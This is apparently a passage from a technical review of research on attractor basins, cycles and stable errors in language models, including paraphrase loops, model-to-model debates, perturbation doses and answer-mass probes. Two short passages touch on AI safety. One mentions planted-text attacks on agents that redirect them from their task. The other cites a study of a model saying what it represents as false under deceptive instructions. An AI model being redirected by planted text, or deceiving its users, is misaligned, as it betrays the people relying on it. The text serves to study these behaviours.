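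Drift is a weak warning sign of failure, even for the problem it suits best. If the stable and unstable groups in Shi and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are the same size, flagging every unstable item would catch about 68 per cent of the failures, but 66 per cent of the flagged answers would be correct. That calculation covers only facts and problems that the model got right in their original form. When the model gets an item wrong in every form, there is no reason to expect the state to drift. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that consistently wrong knowledge can receive a high stability score.

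Chen and colleagues found an extreme case of the same limit. Llama-3.2-1B answered only about 8 of 300 logic questions from the ReClor benchmark correctly, and the paper's instability score had an AUROC of 0.054 for detecting errors, meaning that correct answers were almost always less stable than wrong ones. They attribute this to the model being stable while wrong. The exact figure is weak evidence about logical reasoning because there were so few correct answers and the scoring format was strict, but an error detector based on instability would have tended to flag correct answers before wrong ones.

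The errors that remain after such a filter are also the hardest for a user to notice. Asking again or rephrasing the question exposes an unstable error, because the answers disagree. A model that has learned a misconception gives the same answer each time, and a user can mistake that consistency for knowledge. Detecting that kind of error requires evidence about the world, such as a reference text or a calculation that someone can check.

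## Feeding a model's output back to it

Researchers can feed a model's output back to it as many times as they like and see whether the output settles. Each step applies the same rule, as in a looped transformer, but to a whole text.

A model that is repeatedly fed its own output will eventually enter a cycle if it always picks the most probable token and receives only its latest output as input. This is because output length is capped, so there are finitely many possible texts. One must eventually recur, and the same sequence then follows it each time. Finding a cycle is therefore informative only if the cycle is short or appears quickly. For comparison, a rule that assigned each of a million possible texts a random successor would take about 1,250 steps on average to reach its first repeat.

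### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the text tends to alternate between two forms. They had eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences and then keep paraphrasing the results, for 15 rounds in total. In one example, the texts of rounds 7 and 9 both began "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard", while round 8 had "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

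The periodicity score, used to detect cycles, is 1 minus the average edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, where distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. When every round was compared with every other, even-numbered rounds resembled each other and so did odd-numbered rounds, which is better evidence of a cycle.

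The procedure made settling more likely. In each round, the model produced ten paraphrases and the researchers kept the most probable one. The cycle weakened when they instead kept a random paraphrase or the least probable one.

Wang and colleagues also tried to break the cycle in other ways, using longer texts.

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
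| Synonyms for 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

None of these changes removed the cycle. It also persisted at higher temperatures, until the output became nonsense. Because the edits were made after every round, the test doesn't show whether the loop would recover from a single disturbance.

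When the prompt also included the text before the latest one and required a paraphrase different from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three, which suggests that the instruction helps set the cycle's length. If a paraphrase must differ only from the latest text, the text before it is an obvious candidate, since it has the right meaning and the model already assigned it a high probability.

The cycle also persisted when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns. These networks do not share a hidden-state space, so a basin inside any one of them cannot explain the joint cycle. A shared preference for the same wordings can explain it, and all four could have learned that preference from similar text.

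### Conversations between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping studied a less constrained loop. Two models debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. The debaters were either two copies of the same model (self-play) or one of 17 pairings drawn from seven different models (mixed play).

The self-play debates began similarly, then drifted towards a style characteristic of each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed combative and Nemotron became intense and agreeable. Repeated runs ended in similar styles, and so did conversations without assigned sides. Ko and Geiping also recount a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In over 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies turned to philosophy,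 then expressed gratitude to each other, and finally exchanged symbols.

The basins here are regions of similar text, not of hidden states, because a separate, much smaller model converted each reply into 384 numbers.

The main measure of whether these regions are distinct has a flaw. It takes the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, and divides it by the average squared distance of the model's replies from their own centre. Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models they scored were between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score cannot fall below 1, because the numerator equals

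spread of A + spread of B + (distance between centres)²

and the denominator is the spread of A. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. The gradual separation of the debates and the agreement between repeated runs are better evidence.

In mixed play, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than their self-play replies. Some of this difference is expected, because the replies came from one conversation instead of two.

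Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's self-play position, where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most (0.67) and Claude Haiku the least (0.27), so they describe Claude Haiku as a strong attractor. However, the measure also counts random variation between replies as movement towards the partner, so the scores need a baseline. Suppose two models' centres are 1 unit apart and every reply lies 1 unit from its centre, in its own perpendicular direction. Even if neither model influences the other, the formula gives a movement of 0.33 towards the partner and a sideways drift of 0.75. Claude Haiku's measured values were similar, at 0.27 and 0.73. Analysing a second self-play run as if it were a mixed one would show how much of the measured movement is due to the partner.

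A model's partner probably does have some influence on it, since Claude Haiku's partners commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. The models' stated positions only partly matched the text measurements. The Gemini and GPT models softened their positions as their replies became more like their partners'. Grok's replies also became more like its partners', but its position stayed extreme. Two models can therefore end up in the same "basin" of text while still disagreeing about the question.

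### Disturbing a running loop

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, by Kaplanski, tests the basins directly by disturbing the loop partway through a run. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, and each output was appended to the text before the next step. The model saw only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted between 20 and 400 tokens from late in a different run, so the new text was something the loop might have produced itself.

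Kaplanski then embedded the last 4,000 characters at each step and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters, which serve as the basins. Through sampling alone, two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time.

The table gives results for 200 disturbed runs at each dose. A run counts as a lasting switch if it changed clusters at the insertion and was still in the new cluster at the end.

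| Tokens inserted | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over sampling | Lasting switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

By the first measure, about 40 tokens are enough to redirect half the runs, though the 95 per cent interval is 8.5 to 242. By the strictest measure, even 400 tokens rarely redirect a run. Of the 69 runs that jumped when 400 tokens were inserted, 32 stayed in the new cluster, 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended somewhere else.

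Only 13 of the 69 runs went back, which is weak evidence of a restoring force. A run that wanders freely among 12 clusters will sometimes return by chance, so a useful baseline would be how often an undisturbed run is in the same cluster at steps 14 and 29.

The result also depends on how much text the loop keeps. With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted text drops out of the prompt after 10 to 15 steps. When Kaplanski removed the limit, the share of runs that jumped and ended outside their original cluster rose from about 36 to 53 per cent at 400 tokens, and reached 79 per cent at 1,500. These runs may not have crossed into a new basin, because the inserted text was still in the prompt and the model was still responding to it.

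### Appended, replaced and dialogue loops

Other loops replaced the old text with the new output at every step. In one, the model paraphrased the text, and in another it summarised and then negated it. Any text inserted into these loops became the next state, replacing the original text entirely. Nearly every insertion changed the final cluster, which made both loops seem extremely fragile. To avoid this replacement, Kaplanski ran a second version in which the model saw the inserted text for one step and only the model's own output carried over. The table compares the two versions at 200 tokens, with 50 runs in each cell.

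| Loop | Inserted text stays in the state | Model sees it once |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, append | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappeared. Even in the appending loop, 36 per cent is about what sampling alone produced in the main experiment.

A dialogue between a curious user and a helpful assistant changed cluster easily, but inserting more text did not make it switch more often. With off-topic text, the switch rate was 70 per cent at 20 tokens and 58 per cent at 400. If the inserted text were causing the switches, longer insertions should have caused more. Much of the switching may be ordinary divergence between runs. The 34.7 per cent figure doesn't measure that divergence for the dialogue, because it comes from the appending loop.

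Kaplanski also found that the same insertion switched 78 per cent of dialogues at step 15 but 52 per cent at step 25, and suggested that basins become harder to leave over time. However, the runs had only four steps to drift apart after the insertion at step 25, which could also explain the lower rate. Measuring both groups the same number of steps after the insertion would separate the two explanations.

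### When a cluster only looks like a basin

Kaplanski warns that an apparent basin may come from the prompt template or from sampling, and gives measurements to support this. If a loop has basins, its early state should predict its final cluster. In the paraphrase loop, a classifier given the state at step 10 predicted the final cluster with 90 per cent accuracy. The starting texts came in families, such as philosophical prompts and requests for practical advice. On families the classifier had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent. The same test lowered accuracy from 60 to 34 per cent in dialogue, but only from 80 to 73 per cent in the appending loop. Much of the apparent evidence for settling therefore came from the classifier recognising the type of prompt.

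The number of basins also depends on the clustering method. Clustering by density gave only two basins in the appending loop, so a "switch" between the 12 original clusters may be a small move within one large region. The rate of lasting switches at 400 tokens was 16 per cent with the original 12 clusters, 39.5 per cent with density clustering and 10 per cent with four clusters.

The study has a single author, and its dose measurements come from one model. The broad differences between types of loop also appeared in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model from the same company. The distinction between a brief and a lasting switch is useful whether or not basins explain it. Many tests of planted-text attacks on AI agents check only whether the agent obeys at once, not whether it then returns to its task or stays redirected, and those are different problems.

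### Sentences that trap a masked model

The clearest examples of stable falsehoods come from the BERT experiments in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*. At each step, Sana and colleagues hid one randomly chosen token of a sentence and let BERT fill it in. Every token has some chance of appearing, so the process can eventually leave any sentence. It therefore has no attractors in the strict sense, though it can get stuck in traps for a while.

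Thirty runs of 10,000 steps each produced 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average. In four of them, every token was BERT's first choice given the others. The longest-lasting, a row of 15 full stops, continued for 4,950 steps. In the other 13, at least one token was not the first choice, but its neighbours kept the sentence stable.

Some traps were fluent but false sentences. One run spent its last 8,000 steps on a sentence about ornamental guacamole being made in twentieth-century England by filling wooden jars with vegetables. Sana and colleagues attribute such traps to how words occur together in the training text.

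They also prove a limit on how easily the process can escape. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the score of a current token and that of any replacement that would leave the trap, τ the temperature and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The chance of leaving in one step is then at most

|V| e^(−Δ/τ)

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. For the row of full stops, Δ was 7.46 and τ was 1, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 17 on the probability. A probability cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the theorem is correct but doesn't explain why this trap lasted so long.

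Another of their tests comes closer to demonstrating a basin. They defined a region as all 100-token texts with at least 90 exclamation marks, and generated 200 texts at its edge, with exactly 90. For each text, they calculated the average effect of the next update, and in all 200 cases it was to increase the number of exclamation marks. The process pulls texts at the edge back inside, as a basin should, although the text it pulls them towards is meaningless.

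### Repetition as a rival explanation

Language models tend to repeat text that is already in their prompt, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues draw on earlier work on this effect to explain the cycles they observed. The effect could account for much of the settling in conversations and in loops that append each output to the prompt, because the earlier text stays in the prompt, where the model can copy its own phrases and style.

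A fixed list of preferences can explain the paraphrase cycles. If the most probable paraphrase of sentence A is B, and the most probable paraphrase of B is A, the loop alternates between them forever, as it would with a lookup table containing those two entries. Direct copying cannot explain the cycles, because the model receives only the latest text.

Repeating text can also be an attractor. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a loop in which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct receives its whole distribution of next-token probabilities as input, instead of a single sampled token. With the prompt and the length of the fed-back window fixed, the loop is a repeated map on continuous states, so the standard mathematics of attractors applies. Depending on the temperature and on how strongly the researchers steered one of the model's layers, the loop either settled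 into an attractor of repeating text or behaved chaotically.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models that refine a whole passage at once and reuse their previous guess at each step. The researchers froze everything except that guess and applied the update 200 times. The relative change per update fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, which means the guess had essentially reached a fixed point. In normal use the rest of the state keeps changing, so the fixed point can move before the guess reaches it.

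Text loops can therefore settle, cycle and preserve false statements. This matters for agents that work for many steps on their own output. It is much weaker evidence about why a chatbot gives a particular answer to a single question, because the model gives that answer before the loop completes its first round. Researchers could collect the false statements that a model's loops settle on and check whether the model also gives them when asked directly. If it does, they would still need to disturb its hidden states during the direct answer to find out whether a basin or a learned preference for those words is responsible.

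## Testing answer probability as a simpler explanation

A learned preference for certain words could also explain why a model answers a single question consistently. If one answer is far more probable than any other, a small disturbance will not change the model's answer, whether or not the network has basins.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the first has a logit 6 higher than the second. The first answer then has a probability of 0.998, and a disturbance that cuts the gap by 1 lowers this probability to 0.993. If the gap is only 0.2, the first answer has a probability of 0.55, and the same disturbance lowers it to 0.31, so the preferred answer flips. The answer looks stable in the first case and fragile in the second, even though no state has converged in either. The disturbance changed the gap by 1 both times, and no later step reduced that change.

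The same numbers can explain consistency between samples. With a gap of 6, all 20 samples will agree about 95 per cent of the time. With a gap of 0.2, a typical split is 11 to 9.

Answer probability cannot be the whole explanation, because plateaus also appear in late hidden states, before the model computes any probabilities. But it could explain results that researchers measured only at the output. For example, Liang and colleagues added noise to their prompts and checked only whether the model still produced the right code. With a large logit gap, it would do so even if the noise passed through every layer undiminished.

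### Answer mass and concentration

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed that answer probability also explains what researchers find when they probe or steer hidden states. They call this the Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis. Their "answer basin" is the set of all continuations that give the same answer, so it is a set of texts and not a basin of attraction. The answer's mass is the total probability of those continuations:

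m(a) = Σ P(y), over all continuations y that give the answer a

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.4 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.3. Paris then has a mass of 0.7. If Lyon has 0.2 and Nice 0.1, the concentration of the answers is the sum of the squared masses:

C = Σ m(a)² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

This is also the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. It would still be 0.54 if Lyon had a mass of 0.7 and Paris 0.2, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right.

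Next-token entropy can differ sharply from answer concentration. If a model is equally likely to begin its answer in three ways that all lead to Paris, its first-token entropy is 1.10, but its answer concentration is 1. Conversely, if a model gives each digit of a five-digit code a probability of 0.9, it looks confident at every step, but the whole code has a probability of only 0.59.

Under this hypothesis, the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt should lie further along a certain direction when the concentration is higher. The hidden state at an answer's last token should lie further along another direction when that answer has more mass. Each direction should be the same for all questions. Since right answers usually have more mass than wrong ones, a probe that seems to detect correctness could be detecting mass.

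### Predicting concentration before the answer

Yu and colleagues tested the first part on four models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions designed to reveal social bias (BBQ) and multiple-choice questions about safety (SafetyBench). For GSM8K, they estimated concentration from 64 sampled solutions to each problem.

For the other two benchmarks, they calculated it from the logits of the option letters. Models often favour an option because of its position, so they averaged over every assignment of options to letters. Suppose a model favours answer A over answer B by 1 logit and also favours whichever option comes first by 2 logits. The gap in A's favour is 3 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The average is 1, which is the preference for the answer itself.

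A linear probe trained on 500 questions then scored new ones from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often, in a pair of questions, the probe gave the higher score to the one with the higher concentration. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Model | GSM8K | BBQ | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.6% | 73.9% | 68.0% |
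| Gemma-3-4B | 75.5% | 63.5% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.2% | 74.5% | 63.4% |

The GSM8K results are the most interesting because the model writes out its reasoning before answering, yet the hidden state at the end of the prompt already contains some information about how much its later answers will agree. But a probe that recognised difficult problems, perhaps by their length or the number of steps they need, would also beat 50 per cent. The strict form of the hypothesis, which Yu and colleagues describe as an idealisation, requires the right order for every pair of questions with different concentrations, so these results support only a looser version.

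The finding suggests another interpretation of Akarlar's predictor, which estimated how often a model would hallucinate, using its hidden state before it wrote anything. That frequency estimates the total probability of the wrong answers, so we would expect the correlation if hidden states simply carry information about answer probabilities.

### Probes trained where mass and correctness disagree

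To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on two sets of questions. The right answer had much more mass than the wrong one in the aligned set and much less in the conflict set. They labeled the right answer as positive in both sets.

Each probe then chose answers to the same unseen questions. The researchers compared it with a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On ARC-Challenge (a set of science questions), BBQ and SafetyBench, probes trained on the aligned set beat this baseline in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while probes trained on the conflict set did worse than it in all 12. If a probe had learned to detect correctness itself, its performance should not depend so heavily on its training questions.

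The contrast was weaker when models reasoned freely. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had each probe pick one. The aligned probe picked a correct solution for 78.7 per cent of 188 test problems and the conflict probe for 70.7 per cent, a difference of 15 problems. Training on conflicting examples made the probe worse but did not make it systematically pick wrong answers. Random selection would be a useful baseline, because it would often succeed on problems the model usually solves. In a separate GSM8K comparison, the aligned probe did better for all four main models, but with Gemma-3-4B even the conflict probe beat that comparison's baseline.

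A second experiment removed right answers from the training data. For each of 100 questions, the probe was trained to score the wrong answer with the most mass above the wrong answer with the least. The table shows how often this probe chose the right answer on ARC-Challenge, compared with probes trained on pairs of answers with a large difference in mass.

| Model | Log-probability baseline | Trained on pairs with a large mass gap | Trained on wrong answers only |
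|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

On SafetyBench, the probes trained only on wrong answers beat the baseline by 5 to 15 points. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because it shows that a probe can appear to detect correctness well even when its training labels don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

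However, the margin over the baseline is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline scores each answer on its own, while the masses used to train the probes come from a model given all the options together. A stricter baseline would be the option the model itself prefers, because the probe learned to reproduce that preference.

### Truth or probability

These experiments separate probability mass from the benchmark's labels, but not from what the model represents as true. A model that has learned a misconception may represent it as true and also give it the most mass. A probe for the model's own representation of truth would then fail on the conflict set, just as a probe for mass would.

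One way to separate truth from answer probability is to make a model say something it represents as false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a game with honest and deceptive instructions. When the model is honest, its output matches the true answer, so a probe trained on honest responses could be detecting either one. Under deceptive instructions, these probes still indicated the true answer in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. The middle layers therefore seem to hold information about the truth that differs from what the model is about to say.

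Other results fit the probability account better. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a truth probe on conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. The claim in Yu and colleagues' title that "we are not probing or steering concepts" is therefore too broad. What a probe measures may depend on its layer and training examples.

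### A steering vector that favours the leading answer

Yu and colleagues also tested steering, but only in Gemma-3-4B. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, using 100 BBQ questions and 300 SafetyBench questions in which the right answer had more mass. They then added the resulting fixed vector to the model's hidden states at a middle or late layer while it scored the answers to other questions.

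Whichever answer began with more probability, right or wrong, gained more log-probability from the vector. The vector was the same in both cases, so it did not simply push the model towards correct answers.

The effect resembles lowering the temperature. For example, multiplying every logit by 1.2 turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 2.4, whichever answer is ahead. Any change that sharpens the model's predictions could therefore have the same effect. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show whether this direction matters.

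Another useful test would be to steer with a vector from questions in which the wrong answer has more probability mass. That vector still runs from wrong to right, but it also runs from more mass to less, so the hypothesis predicts that it will shift the model towards the less probable answer. A two-dimensional plot gives this some indirect support, since vectors from the two kinds of question pointed in nearly opposite directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

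Questions with larger mass gaps also produced longer vectors, which steered the model more strongly. Giving the vectors equal lengths removed much of the difference in strength. A comparison of steering towards two supposed basins could therefore be misleading if one vector is longer only because the model was more confident on the questions used to compute it.

### Which studies control for probability

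Studies that probe for a basin, or steer towards one, need to show that their results do not come from answer probability alone. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, offer a good method for probes. They first predicted a model's errors from everything available outside its hidden states, including the prompt, the response, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they measured how much the hidden states improved that prediction.

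They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a number that does not exist. The second had about 1,750 multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Other information alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
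| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

On the recall task, hidden states added almost nothing to the other information used to predict errors, so the AUROC of 0.944 is not strong evidence that hidden states reveal errors. The task left little room for improvement because the same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test data. In Qwen, the number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983.

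On the multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response. Hidden states therefore contain some information that the output does not, but a weak baseline can exaggerate how much. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline, hidden states appeared to add more, even though overall detection got worse.

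Few of the results in earlier sections pass a test like this. Shi and colleagues came closest, but adding an item's stability to the output features raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.002. Adding CKA, a standard measure of how similarly two sets of hidden states are arranged, raised it almost as much, so the small gain is not specific to their way of measuring drift.

Du and colleagues measured logit gaps directly in their study of rounding errors. Liang and colleagues compared their geometric margin with entropy, which partly controls for answer probability. But entropy at one token does not measure the probability of an answer, and the comparison did not show whether the margin still separates known from unknown facts when the answers are equally probable.

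Akarlar's patching experiment has no such control. Wrong completions outnumbered correct ones on 18 of the 27 prompts that produced both, and correct ones outnumbered wrong ones on only 7. Those 7 prompts could provide a test. If corruption was easier only because disturbances favour the leading answer, as in the steering experiment, correction should be easier than corruption on these prompts, whereas a deep basin of hallucination should still make corruption easier.

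Cherukuri and Varshney used random and perpendicular pushes as controls. These test whether the direction of steering matters, but not whether that direction represents hallucination or the more probable answer. Yu and colleagues also found that hidden states for right and wrong answers overlap more as the difference in probability mass shrinks. Cherukuri and Varshney may therefore have separated right from wrong answers better on some benchmarks because the models' preferences were stronger on those.

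The concept attractors proposed by Chytas and Singh have a similar problem. Chytas and Singh passed the average hidden state for text about Harry Potter through the model's output layer, and the top tokens included "Harry", "wizard" and "Hogwarts". Adding that average to a hidden state may therefore raise the probability of those words directly, even if the average is not an attractor.

Controlling for answer probability matters less for the looped networks. Ren and Liu started the same network from many hidden states on the same puzzle and tracked where each state went, so their evidence for competing regions does not depend on the probability of an answer.

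### Whether basins could produce the probabilities

Controlling for probability can also hide a real basin. A model computes its next-token probabilities from its final hidden state, so if a basin determines that state, it also determines the probabilities. Comparing only answers with equal probability would then remove part of the effect researchers want to detect. Drift added very little to the prediction of errors in Shi and colleagues' test, but this result does not rule out basins.

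Pham's work on memory networks shows how probability and basins can have a common cause. Training the network of 250 on/off units described earlier with logistic loss gradually increases the margin, which is the support for a unit's correct value relative to the typical variation in its input. As the margin grows, so does the guaranteed size of the basins.

A larger margin also makes the units more confident. Suppose the typical variation in a unit's input is 10. With a margin of 0.4, the input supporting the correct value is 4, which gives that value a probability of 0.98, and the stored pattern should survive errors in up to 4 per cent of the units. With a margin of 0.8, the probability is 0.9997 and the pattern should survive errors in up to 16 per cent. Researchers who compared only patterns with equal confidence could therefore miss most of the variation in basin size, even though the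 basins are real.

Even so, confidence can change without changing the basins. Doubling every connection in this network makes each unit more confident but leaves the basins unchanged, because an update depends only on the sign of the input. Similarly, raising a language model's temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of an answer with a logit gap of 6 from 0.998 to 0.88, but the hidden states stay the same until the model samples its first token.

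If basins do produce the probabilities, different wordings of a question should end with similar logit gaps. Suppose two wordings start with states of 0.1 and 0.5, and the output layer multiplies the state by 6 to get the gap. Without further layers, the gaps are 0.6 and 3, which give the leading answer probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95. After four applications of tanh(2x), the states are 0.854 and 0.956 and the gaps are 5.1 and 5.7, so the difference between the gaps has fallen from 2.4 to 0.6.

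Researchers could test for attraction over several layers by estimating the logit gap from the hidden state at each layer for many wordings of the same question. Logits are better than probabilities here because probabilities near 1 look alike even when the logits are far apart. Similar gaps at the last layer would not be enough to show attraction, since a single steep layer could also produce them. Attraction over several layers predicts that the gaps for different wordings will converge gradually, and will converge again if researchers push one of the states away partway through.
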